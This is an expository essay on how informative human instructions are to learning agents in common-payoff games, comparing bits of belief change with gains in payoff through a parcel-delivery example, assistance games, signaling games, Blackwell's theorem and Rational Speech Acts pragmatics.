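# How informative human instructions are to learning agents in cooperative games

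## The setting: a human who knows, an agent that learns, and a shared payoff

Researchers who study how people instruct AI agents often model the exchange as a cooperative game. The human knows something relevant to what the agent should do, such as a goal, a preference, or a fact about the task, that the agent does not know. The human sends a message, the agent acts, and both receive the same payoff. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game.

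A message here is anything the human says or signals to the agent, whether an order, a description, a correction or an answer. Its informativeness can mean how much it changes the agent's beliefs, measured in bits (one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely), or how much it improves the agent's actions, measured in payoff. The two measures can differ because an agent can learn a great deal that it has no use for.

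### An agent with a parcel

Suppose an agent has to deliver a parcel, either quickly or slowly. If the parcel is fragile, delivering it quickly would be a disaster. The parcel also comes from one of eight shelves in a warehouse, but the shelf doesn't affect how the agent should deliver it. Only the human knows whether the parcel is fragile and which shelf it comes from.

A state is a full description of whatever the agent may be unsure about. There are sixteen states here, one for each combination of the eight shelves and the two parcel types, sturdy and fragile. The agent's actions are the two speeds. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and the payoffs are as follows.

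| | Sturdy parcel | Fragile parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 10 | −60 |
| Slow delivery | 4 | 4 |

Before any message arrives, the agent has a prior belief, which is a probability for each state. The agent gives fragility a probability of 0.1 and each shelf a probability of 1/8, and treats fragility and shelf location as independent. Fast delivery yields 10 if the parcel is not fragile and −60 if it is, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. Slow delivery always yields 4. Without a message, the agent should therefore deliver slowly, even though the parcel is probably not fragile.

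A policy is a rule that assigns a move to everything a player might observe. The human's policy assigns a message to each state, and the agent's policy assigns a speed to each message. Even with only two messages, the human has 65,536 possible policies and the agent has four, which makes 262,144 combinations.

When a message does arrive, the agent replaces its prior with a posterior belief, the probabilities it holds in light of the message. Bayes' rule gives the conversion. Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, write it out for the receiver of a message:

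P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) / P(message)

The last term on the right is the overall probability of the message, summed over all the states in which the human might have sent it. The first term is the human's policy, the probability that the human would send this message in this state. An agent therefore cannot update on a message without some assumption about how the human picks messages.

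*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the human knows which of two target shapes they are building. At one point, the first shape calls for a block at the side, while for the second a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The robot assumes that a human with two equally good moves picks one at random. If the human places a block at the side, that move had probability 1 if the goal was the first shape and 1/2 if it was the second. A robot that began with a prior of 1/2 for the first shape therefore moves to a posterior of 2/3, while one that began at 1/4 reaches only 2/5. Although both robots saw the same move and made the same assumption about the human, the one that began at 1/4 still favors the wrong shape if the first shape was the goal.

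### The assistance game

The block-building task is an assistance game, a common-payoff game in which the human knows the goal and the agent must infer it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formal definition, and their title is the other name for the same model. The game consists of these parts:

- S, the set of states of the world that both players can see;
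- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- Θ, the set of possible goals, of which one, θ, is the true one;
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward that both players receive;
- P₀, the prior over starting states and goals, known to both;
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards.

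(The word "state" is narrower here than in the parcel example, since it leaves out what the human alone knows. The parcel's fragility and shelf would go into θ.)

The game begins with a starting state and a goal drawn at random. Only the human sees the goal. In each round, both players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. The next state is then drawn at random. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the human move first in each round so that the robot can respond to the human's move. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

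Teaching by the human and learning by the robot both follow from the shared reward, though the definition requires neither. An example from the 2016 paper shows how. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips may well conclude that the human wants paperclips and make ninety, worth 46.8. If the robot instead takes one of each as a sign of near-indifference, it will make fifty of each, worth 50. So the human should make one of each, giving up 0.04 to gain 3.2.

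The model differs here from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal by watching them pursue it and assumes that they act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such behavior is not, in general, part of the best pair of policies.

They also prove that, because θ is the only thing the human knows and the robot does not, there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on θ, the current state, and the robot's belief about θ. The players can ignore the rest of the history. Anything a human's move achieves beyond its direct effect on the world, it can achieve by changing that belief.

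The optimal pair in this result is the best that the human and the robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the goal. Real users do not agree with their software beforehand on what each gesture will mean. The optimal pair is also hard to find. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe exact solutions as intractable in general for a robot that has to plan as it goes, because it must plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold.

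Some versions of the game change the payoff. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) includes one in which the robot outputs an estimate of the reward function instead of acting in the world, and both players are scored on the estimate's accuracy. This version rewards learning directly, while the usual one rewards it only to the extent that the robot acts on what it has learned.

One round of the game is usually enough to analyze a single message. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in three steps. The human observes the hidden goal θ and acts. The assistant observes that action, but not θ, and then acts. Both receive a reward r(a_H, a_A; θ), which depends on the two actions and the goal. In the paper's model, the pair plays many rounds, and θ may change from one to the next.

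### When the human's moves are only messages

The human's paperclips were valuable in themselves and also gave the robot information about θ. A sentence usually only gives information. When the reward r depends only on the agent's action and the hidden fact, the assistance game becomes a communication game, in which informed players send messages before someone acts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore class communication games as a subclass of assistance games. Bhatt and Buro compare such messages, which economists call cheap talk, to a car's turn indicators, because the outcome of a drive depends on what the drivers do, not on whether the indicator is lit.

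There can be more than one informed player. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version in which two players each make a private observation. The observations may be correlated, and both players know the joint prior. They exchange messages, a third player takes one action, and all three receive the same reward. In one of the paper's examples, a physician and a diagnostic model hold different evidence about the same patient and have to agree on a treatment after a short exchange. The parcel game is a simpler case in which one side knows everything relevant and the other acts.

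The simplest of these games is the signaling game that the philosopher David Lewis made famous in *Convention* (1969). It has two states, two signals and two acts. The sender sees the state and sends a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and acts. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not.

| | Receiver does act 1 | Receiver does act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 |
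| State 2 | 0 | 1 |

The signals do not appear in the table because they have no effect on payoffs and no meaning of their own. The sender has four possible policies (two that use a different signal for each state, two that always send the same one) and the receiver also has four, which makes sixteen pairs. If the states are equally likely, two of those pairs earn 1 every time. In one, signal A goes with state 1 and signal B with state 2, and in the other the signals are swapped. Another two earn 0 every time, because the sender uses one of these codes and the receiver uses the other. The remaining twelve earn 1/2 on average, which is what the receiver would get by guessing.

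*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) uses Lewis's term "signalling system" for a pair of policies that always matches act to state. A signalling system is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and in this case either player would do strictly worse. Some of the pairs that earn 1/2 are also Nash equilibria, such as one in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, so a shared payoff does not guarantee that two players will reach a signalling system.

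Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, illustrate the game with the legend of Paul Revere's ride. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British are coming and hangs one lantern in the belfry if they come by land, two if by sea. Revere sees the lanterns and prepares the matching defense. The opposite code would have worked just as well if both men had used it. Lepore and Stone point out that the theory gives no way to decide whether one lantern is a report that the British are coming by land or an order to man the land defenses. In a game with one right act for each state, Revere does the same thing under either reading.

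The sender and receiver can even be the same person at different times. *Convention for One* (2026) describes a woman who takes a pill in the middle of the night and tips over the bottle so that in the morning she will know she has taken it. An upright bottle could have carried the same message equally well.

### Where the models come from

Lewis wanted to explain how language could rest on convention. W. V. Quine had objected that the first convention could not have been an agreement, because the parties would have needed a language to make it in. Lewis found the basis for an answer in Thomas Schelling's work on coordination games, where players want to match their choices and have more than one good way to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a convention on Lewis's account is an arbitrary solution to a recurring problem of this kind. It can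 arise without anyone proposing it, and it lasts because nobody has a reason to deviate while the others conform.

Economists had already studied common payoffs. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began a line of work on organizations whose members share a goal but have different information and control different decisions. The parcel agent and its human fit the definition of a team that the engineers Ho and Chu later gave: an organization with a single payoff common to all its members, each of whom receives certain information and controls a certain decision.

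The 2016 paper introduced a shared payoff to the problem of giving a machine the right objective. An earlier model of assistance, by Alan Fern and colleagues, treated the human as part of the environment, which the assistant had to predict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player with choices, who can therefore have an incentive to teach. They also contrast their game with the economic model of an employer and an employee, in which problems arise because the employee has their own desires. The robot in the assistance game has no desires of its own and differs from the human only in what it knows. This is a strong assumption, because it means the robot already wants whatever the human wants and lacks only the details. Assuming such an agent is not evidence that anyone has built one.

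Even between such an agent and its human, the value of a message depends on more than its words. It depends on the decision at stake. If slow delivery had a payoff of 12 instead of 4, the agent would go slowly whether or not the parcel was fragile, so news about fragility could not improve its choice. It also depends on how the agent interprets the message, because an agent that asks why the human mentioned the stairs may learn more than one that takes the remark at face value. The form of the message matters too. "Deliver it slowly" settles today's delivery, while "it is fragile" would also help whoever has to stack the parcel tomorrow. The game assumes that human and agent have the same interests, but in practice they may not. A human who earned a bonus for every fast delivery would have a reason to call every parcel sturdy, and the agent would then have a reason to stop listening. Finally,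 a red sticker on the box helps only if human and agent have come to use red stickers in the same way.

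## What a message is worth: change in belief and change in payoff

Suppose the human in the parcel example has time to tell the agent either which of the eight shelves the parcel came from or whether it is fragile, but not both. The shelf number would change the agent's beliefs far more, but only the fragility report could change what the agent does. The two reports therefore rank in opposite orders when measured in bits and in payoff, and the parcel game is small enough to calculate both measures.

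### The change in belief

The simplest measure is surprisal, which depends only on how probable a message was before it arrived:

surprisal(m) = −log₂ P(m)

A message certain to arrive has a surprisal of 0 bits, and surprisal rises by one bit each time a message's probability halves. Each shelf number has a probability of 1/8, so its surprisal is 3 bits. If the human always reports fragility truthfully, "fragile" has a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 3.3 bits, while "sturdy" has a probability of 0.9 and a surprisal of 0.15 bits.

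Entropy is the average surprisal over all the possible answers, and it measures how uncertain the agent is beforehand:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

For the shelf, this comes to 3 bits. For fragility, it is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits, because the agent is already fairly sure that the parcel is sturdy. The two facts are independent, so their entropies add, and the agent starts with 3.47 bits of uncertainty about the full state.

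A message can be surprising without telling the agent anything. If the human drew one of eight words at random without looking at the parcel, each word would have a surprisal of 3 bits and the agent would learn nothing about the parcel. Mutual information avoids this problem by counting only the uncertainty about the state that the message removes:

I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M)

Here S is the state, M is the message, and H(S | M) is the entropy of the agent's posterior belief, averaged over possible messages. The random words leave the agent's entropy at 3.47 bits, so their mutual information with the state is 0. The mutual information is 3 bits for a truthful shelf number and 0.47 bits for a truthful fragility report.

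Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took this idea from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and used it to measure what a scientist can expect to learn from an experiment. Statisticians now call the quantity expected information gain. Sandia Labs' *Learning from Experiments*, a tutorial on experimental design, writes it in an equivalent form that also gives a score to each single observation. For messages, the formula is:

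EIG = Σₘ P(m) D(m), where D(m) = Σₛ P(s | m) log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)]

D(m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, measures how far a particular message moves the agent's belief. It equals the surprisal for a truthful report of a fact and 0 for the random words.

Scoring a single message by how much it lowers the agent's entropy can give a negative number, even when the agent has learned something. Suppose the human says that a mix-up at the packing station has made this parcel as likely to be fragile as not. The agent becomes less certain, and its entropy about fragility rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, but D(m) is 0.74 bits. The two scores are always equal when averaged over all the messages that might arrive.

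Lindley intended the measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, argued that a theory that uses only the probabilities of outcomes and ignores their consequences cannot describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone who has to act. In "Information Value Theory" (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984), he points out that if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Shannon's measure gives news of either event the same score.

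### The change in payoff

Let a₀ be the action the agent would take without a message, and aₘ the action it takes after message m. In state s, the value of the message is the payoff of the second action minus the payoff of the first:

u(aₘ, s) − u(a₀, s)

The agent usually doesn't know the state even after the message, so it can only estimate this difference by averaging over its posterior belief:

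v(m) = maxₐ E[u(a, s) | m] − E[u(a₀, s) | m]

Both terms use the new belief. The question is how much better the new action is than the old one, given what the agent now knows. The expected value of information is the average of v(m) over all the messages that might arrive:

EVI = Σₘ P(m) v(m) = Σₘ P(m) maxₐ E[u(a, s) | m] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

In the parcel game, the agent delivers slowly if it hears nothing, for a payoff of 4. The possible messages then compare as follows.

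| Message | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Agent's action | Value (payoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one shelf number | 0.125 | 3 | slow | 0 |
| "Fragile" | 0.1 | 3.3 | slow | 0 |
| "Sturdy" | 0.9 | 0.15 | fast | 6 |

The shelf number has an expected value of 0. The fragility report has an expected value of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, all of it from the answer the agent expected. "Fragile" is a much bigger surprise, but it adds no payoff because the agent had already chosen the cautious action.

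The value of each message depends on the agent's prior belief. If only 5 percent of parcels were fragile, fast delivery would have an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5, and the agent would deliver quickly unless told otherwise. "Sturdy" would then be worth 0, and "fragile" would be worth 64, because the agent would switch from fast delivery, with a payoff of −60, to slow delivery, with a payoff of 4. The agent is indifferent between the two speeds when the probability of fragility is 3/35, or about 0.086. The next table shows what a truthful fragility report is worth for different priors.

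| Prior probability of "fragile" | Average bits | Expected value (payoff) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 3.2 |
| 0.086 | 0.42 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.6 |

The report carries the most bits when the agent has no idea whether the parcel is fragile, but it is most valuable when the agent is indifferent between its two actions. Near that point, even a faint hint can be valuable. A message that lowers the probability of fragility from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the agent's belief by only 0.003 bits, but it is worth 0.4 because the agent switches to fast delivery. A message that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the agent's belief by 2.5 bits but is worth nothing, because the agent does not change its action.

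Bits and payoff are equal in one decision problem. Suppose the agent has nothing to deliver and only has to state a probability for each of the sixteen states, and its payoff is log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. Its best policy is to state its actual beliefs, and its expected payoff is then minus its entropy. The expected value of any message source is therefore exactly its mutual information with the state, and the shelf number is worth 3. Bits measure payoff here because the agent's whole job is to have accurate beliefs about everything. The version of the assistance game that scores the robot's estimate of the reward function comes close to this. For an agent with a parcel to deliver, bits and payoff can differ. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, make the same objection to AI assistants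 that choose their questions by expected information gain, since this can favor a question whose answer has no bearing on the task.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know what the work will cost or what its lowest-bidding rival will ask. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The lower bid wins, and the company's profit is its bid minus its cost if it wins and zero if it loses. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96.

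Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who can reveal either number. Knowing its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, while knowing the rival's bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it. The rival's bid has twice the range of the cost, so stating it to the same precision takes just one more bit, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much. Howard explains that a company that knows the rival's bid can decide whether it wins, by bidding just below that bid or staying out. Knowing its cost only keeps the company from bidding on work that would lose money.

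Learning both numbers is worth 29/96, more than the 28/96 total from learning each one alone. Because the numbers are independent, their information in bits would add, but their payoffs don't, since each fact can change what the company would do with the other. The value of a message therefore depends on what else the agent has heard or will hear.

The expected value of the clairvoyant's information is also an upper limit for any other source of information about the same unknown. Howard advises the company not to hire cost accountants unless their fee is well below 1/96, because no accountant can do better than reveal the cost exactly. In the parcel game, no source of messages about the parcel can have an expected value above 5.4.

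### Why free information pays on average, and when it does harm

The expected value of information is never negative for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and decides alone, provided the information is free. The proof takes two lines. Whatever the message m, the agent could still take its old action a₀, so the best action given m is at least as good:

maxₐ E[u(a, s) | m] ≥ E[u(a₀, s) | m]

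Averaging both sides over the possible messages gives:

Σₘ P(m) maxₐ E[u(a, s) | m] ≥ E[u(a₀, s)] = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

The left side is the payoff the agent expects with the message source, and the right side is the payoff it expects without it. The two are equal only if no message would lead the agent to a better action than a₀, as with the shelf number.

Philosophers usually credit this result to I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. The mathematician Frank Ramsey had also proved it, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Good's proof covers an agent that becomes certain of what it has observed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to uncertain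 evidence, such as a message the agent only half heard.

The result holds on average, but a particular true message can still lower the payoff. Suppose the parcel is fragile, and the human truthfully says that 98 percent of this shipper's goods are sturdy. The agent lowers its probability of fragility from 0.1 to 0.02. Fast delivery now has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 60 = 8.6, so the agent delivers quickly and breaks the parcel. The payoff is −60, whereas it would have been 4 without the message. The message therefore had a value of −64, even though it changed the agent's belief by less than a tenth of a bit.

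If the same sentence came with every parcel from this shipper, the agent would be right to act on it. Over a hundred deliveries, it would gain 6 on each of the 98 sturdy parcels and lose 64 on each of the two fragile ones, for an average gain of 4.6 per parcel. The harm from a fragile parcel would then be bad luck, which the proof allows. But the human in the example knew that the parcel was fragile. If people tend to quote the shipper's record when they would rather not say "fragile", then 0.02 is the wrong posterior. The agent has used the shipper's breakdown of goods when it should have used the human's policy to apply Bayes' rule. Because it isn't updating correctly, the proof no longer applies, and the agent can lose on average too.

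Even perfect information can leave a company worse off. In a 1967 sequel, which Howard and Matheson also reprint, Howard works out how learning its cost could change the bidding company's profit. The information leaves the profit unchanged with probability 19/32, lowers it with probability 7/32, and raises it with probability 6/32. Suppose the company learns that its cost is 0.2. It now bids 1.1 instead of 1.25 to improve its chance of winning. If the rival bids 1.5, the company would have won with either bid, so the lower one reduces its profit by 0.15. The information has a positive expected value only because the gains, though less frequent than the losses, are larger on average.

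Learning the rival's bid is far more valuable, but acting on it can lose the company money. Without this information, the company can never make a loss, since it bids 1.25 and its cost is at most 1. If it learns that the rival will bid 0.6, it does best on average by bidding just under 0.6, but the work may then cost 0.9. Howard puts the probability of such a loss at 1/16.

### Comparing sources for every decision

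Learning the cost of the job and learning the rival's bid have different values because of the decision the company faces. Someone designing a way for people to instruct an agent may not know what the agent will have to decide, so it would help to know that one source of messages is better than another for every possible decision.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studies this ordering. In his terms, an experiment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state, which is also what a human's messaging policy does. One source is more informative than another if an agent can do at least as well with it in every decision problem. Blackwell compares this with a condition that doesn't mention decisions at all: someone who has only the first source's message can imitate the second source by adding random noise. Economists call the second source a garbling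 of the first. In symbols, there must be probabilities G(m′ | m), the same in every state, such that

P₂(m′ | s) = Σₘ G(m′ | m) P₁(m | s)

A garbling can't be better than the original, because an agent with the original could add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with the garbling. Blackwell's theorem is that the converse also holds, so if one source is not a garbling of another, there is some decision for which the first is better than the second. He had proved this only for two states in 1951, and *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) dates his general result to 1953.

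With two states and two messages, each source gives the agent one of two posterior probabilities. One source is more informative than another if the range between its two probabilities contains both of the other's. Suppose two warehouse inspectors put flags on parcels. The cautious inspector flags every fragile parcel, but also a third of the sturdy ones. The strict inspector flags half of the fragile parcels and none of the sturdy ones. A second agent must decide whether to repack each parcel. Repacking gains 10 if the parcel is fragile and loses 10 if it is sturdy, so the agent should repack only if the parcel is more likely fragile than not.

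| Source | P(fragile) if flagged | P(fragile) if not flagged | Average bits | Expected value for delivery | Expected value for repacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fragility report | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Cautious inspector | 0.25 | 0 | 0.14 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Strict inspector | 1 | 0.053 | 0.19 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The full report is at least as useful as either inspector for every decision, because its posteriors of 0 and 1 enclose any others. Neither inspector's pair of posteriors encloses the other's, so Blackwell's order doesn't rank the two inspectors. The delivery agent should prefer the cautious inspector, even though the strict one provides more bits, because parcels the cautious inspector leaves unflagged are certain to be sturdy. The repacking agent should prefer the strict inspector, because only that inspector's flag makes fragility likely enough to act on.

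A source that ranks higher in Blackwell's order is better for every decision, and it always carries at least as many bits. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that such a source spreads the agent's posteriors more widely, which lowers the agent's expected uncertainty under every concave measure, including entropy. But a source that carries more bits may still be worse for the decision at hand.

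Most pairs of sources are like the two inspectors, because "every decision problem" is a very demanding condition, and even more so with a third state. Blackwell considers a two-signal source that sends one signal with probability 0 in the first state, 1/2 in the second and 1 in the third. He shows that it beats another two-signal source only if that source's middle probability is halfway between its outer two. For example, it beats a source with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which looks like a noisier copy of it. If the 0.5 were 0.51, neither source would beat the other.

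To see why, suppose the three states are equally likely, and an agent can take a bet that pays 2 in the middle state and loses 1 in either of the others. With the first source, the bet's expected payoff is exactly 0 whichever signal arrives, so the source is worth nothing. With the altered noisy source, the bet is slightly favorable after one signal and unfavorable after the other, so the source is worth a little. Few people would face this bet, but one such case is enough to invalidate the ranking. Economists have since defined weaker orders that rank more pairs of sources by considering fewer decisions, for example only those in which the best action is higher after a higher signal.

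In some useful cases, sources of information can be ranked regardless of the decision they inform. Suppose a company knows what share of its parcels is fragile and what share has a red label, and wants to find out whether the two traits are independent or occur together at some other known rate. An inspector can check fragile or non-fragile parcels for labels, or check labeled or unlabeled parcels for fragility. Blackwell's analysis of this kind of problem implies that it is best to sample from the rarest of these four groups, whatever decision depends on the answer. The most common group is the worst choice, and the two in between can't be ranked against each other except in special cases.

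### When the sender also has to act

The human in the parcel game only talks. In many joint tasks, both partners act, and each has to guess what the other will do. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, designed a way for an agent to choose its messages in this situation. It scores each message by the expected payoff of its own best action after sending it, minus the expected payoff of its best action before:

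U(M) = (best expected payoff after M) − (best expected payoff before M)

This is the value to the sender, who has to decide whether to speak. The value to the receiver can be different, but Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee note that the two values are the same when the partners have the same preferences, as they would in a common-payoff game.

The main example has two robots that gather observations. One site is worth 2 and a better one is worth 4. The first robot can reach the lesser site at a cost of 1 and the better one at a cost of 2, and its payoff is the value of both robots' observations minus its own travel cost. Trees stand between its partner and the better site, so the first robot estimates only a 10 percent chance that its partner can see the site. A partner that can't see it will stay where it is. The first robot therefore plans to go to the better site itself, for an expected payoff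 of 2. If it tells its partner about the better site, the partner will go there and the first robot can take the lesser one, for a payoff of 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. The message scores the difference, which is 3. Announcing "I will observe from point P2", the better site, scores only 1. Telling the partner the temperature at the center of Alpha Centauri scores 0, for the same reason that the shelf number does.

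A before-and-after score makes sense for a sender, because sending the message changes what the partner will do, but it would mislead a receiver. Suppose the first robot is 99 percent sure that its partner can see the better site, and so expects a payoff of 4.96 from going to the lesser one. The partner then reports that it can't see past a tree. The first robot now expects the partner to stay put, so its best option is to go to the better site for a payoff of 2. Its expected payoff has fallen by 2.96, but its old plan would have earned only 1, so the message was worth 1 to it.

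In this model, even a true message can have a negative expected value. Suppose the partner reports that it can see the better site but doubts that the report got through, so it assumes that the first robot will go there and keeps away. The first robot did receive the report and could send an acknowledgment. If the acknowledgment is sure to arrive, it is worth 2. If it has less than an even chance of arriving, sending it lowers the expected payoff, because the first robot no longer knows which plan its partner is following. With a 40 percent chance, the expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.6.

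The proof that free information helps a decision-maker doesn't apply here, because the robots aren't deciding alone. Two players who could agree in advance on the best pair of policies would still never do worse with an extra communication channel, since they could agree to ignore it. These robots have no such agreement, and each plans using a guess about what the other will do.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also compared their scores with the choices of 32 graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering. Each student played one of two missile defense batteries facing two incoming missiles, A and B. They could stay silent or send one of five messages: that they would shoot down A, that they would shoot down B, that they had both types of interceptor, or the position and warhead size of either missile.

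| Situation | Message with the highest score | Score | Students who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner probably sees both missiles; A has the larger warhead | "I'll shoot down A" | 7.31 | 24 of 32 |
| Bad weather probably hides B from the partner | Position and size of B | 3.64 | 22 of 32 |
| Partner may have no short-range interceptors | "I'll shoot down B" | 2.63 | 27 of 32 |
| Partner probably knows enough already | None scores above 0 | – | Most seemed indifferent |

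In the second situation, nine students preferred to announce that they would shoot down B themselves, the message with the second-highest score. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee suspect that these students didn't think the partner could hit a missile that it couldn't see. In the fourth, the students leaned slightly toward sending a message, although no message had any value. They may have found it hard to see that an ordinarily sensible message was useless here, or they may have been used to talking just to keep in touch. The test was narrow, with only four situations and a short list of ready-made messages, but most students picked the message with the highest payoff in the three situations where talking could help.

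The scores also roughly predicted how much the messages would help. In larger simulated attacks with seven missiles, two computer-controlled batteries suffered average damage of 717 without messages and 652 when they could send them. For pairs of students, the averages were 800 and 710. In one attack, the scores of the three messages that the programs sent added up to 92.0, and the damage was 91.8 lower than without messages. In another, with most of the missiles heading for the same battery, the scores added up to 247 and the actual benefit was 356. The method counts only the immediate effect of each message and leaves out anything the message might contribute to later rounds.

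*A Relevance-based Decision-making Model of Human Sparse, Overloaded, and Indirect Communication* (Jiang, 2024) tests a similar measure on people. It defines the relevance of a signal as the difference it makes to the receiver's well-being. In the experiments, people chose which monster on a map to point out to a player heading for a goal, and they were more likely to choose monsters with higher relevance.

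## How the agent's reading of a message changes what it learns

Suppose the human hands the agent a parcel and says, "Here's one for the Millers." A literal listener takes the message at its conventional meaning, which is true of both sturdy and fragile parcels, so it leaves the probability of fragility at 0.1. A pragmatic listener also considers why the speaker chose this message over the others available. If it expects people to mention fragility, it may conclude that this parcel is sturdy. The two listeners learn different things because they make different assumptions about how the human picks messages.

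### From a literal listener to a pragmatic one

"Avery ate some of the cookies" is literally true even if Avery ate all of them, but most people who hear it conclude that some are left. The philosopher Paul Grice attributed such inferences to listeners' expectation that speakers cooperate by being truthful, informative, relevant and clear. A cooperative speaker who knew that the cookies were gone would have said "all". The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this explanation into a calculation. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents the model in three formulas, each built on the one before.

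The literal listener, L₀, hears an utterance u and rules out every state s in which u is false:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × True(u, s)

True(u, s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if not. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Next comes a speaker, S₁, who knows the state and imagines talking to the literal listener:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of saying u, and α measures how strictly the speaker sticks to the best utterance. The pragmatic listener, L₁, applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

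L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

*Regularized Conventions* (2023) models the cookie sentence as a game with three states (Avery ate none, some but not all, or all) and the three words "none", "some" and "all". Suppose the states are equally likely, no word carries a penalty and α is 1. On hearing "some", the literal listener gives probability 1/2 to "some but not all" and 1/2 to "all". If Avery ate all the cookies, "all" would lead that listener to the truth with probability 1 and "some" with probability 1/2, so the speaker says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. If Avery ate some but not all, "some" is the only true word, so the speaker always says it. The pragmatic listener compares these two probabilities of hearing "some", 1 and 1/3, and gives "some but not all" a probability of 3/4. At α = 4, the speaker favors the more informative word more strongly, and the probability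 rises to 0.94.

A pragmatic listener learns more from the same word than a literal listener does. "Some" moves the literal listener's belief by 0.58 bits and the pragmatic listener's by 0.77 bits, or 1.28 bits if α is 4.

Scontras and colleagues show how the speaker's formula matches Grice's principles. If the literal listener starts with equal probabilities for all states, the formula multiplies three factors: whether u is true, how few states it is true in, and how easy it is to say. Raising α strengthens the last two, but no value of α makes the speaker say something false when a true utterance is available.

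The listener's prior can outweigh the inference from "some" to "not all". Suppose Avery finishes the plate nine times out of ten and never refuses a cookie. A literal listener who hears "some" still gives "all" a probability of 0.9. If the speaker ignores Avery's habits when choosing a word, the pragmatic listener lowers this to 0.75, so "all" is still likely. Effort matters too, because a speaker may avoid the more informative word if it is harder to say. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes experiments in which people's interpretations changed with the price of a message in dollars and with how slow it was to type.

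The agent's reading also assumes that the speaker knows the whole state. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) showed that the inference from "some" to "not all" can disappear when the listener knows that the speaker saw only part of the scene. *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives* (Zhang, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who says that some of today's letters have checks inside. People are less likely to infer "not all" if the speaker has opened only two of the three letters. Similarly, the remark about the Millers is no evidence of sturdiness if the human never looked in the box. A listener can also infer the speaker's horizon, the number of later decisions the speaker had in mind, from the message.

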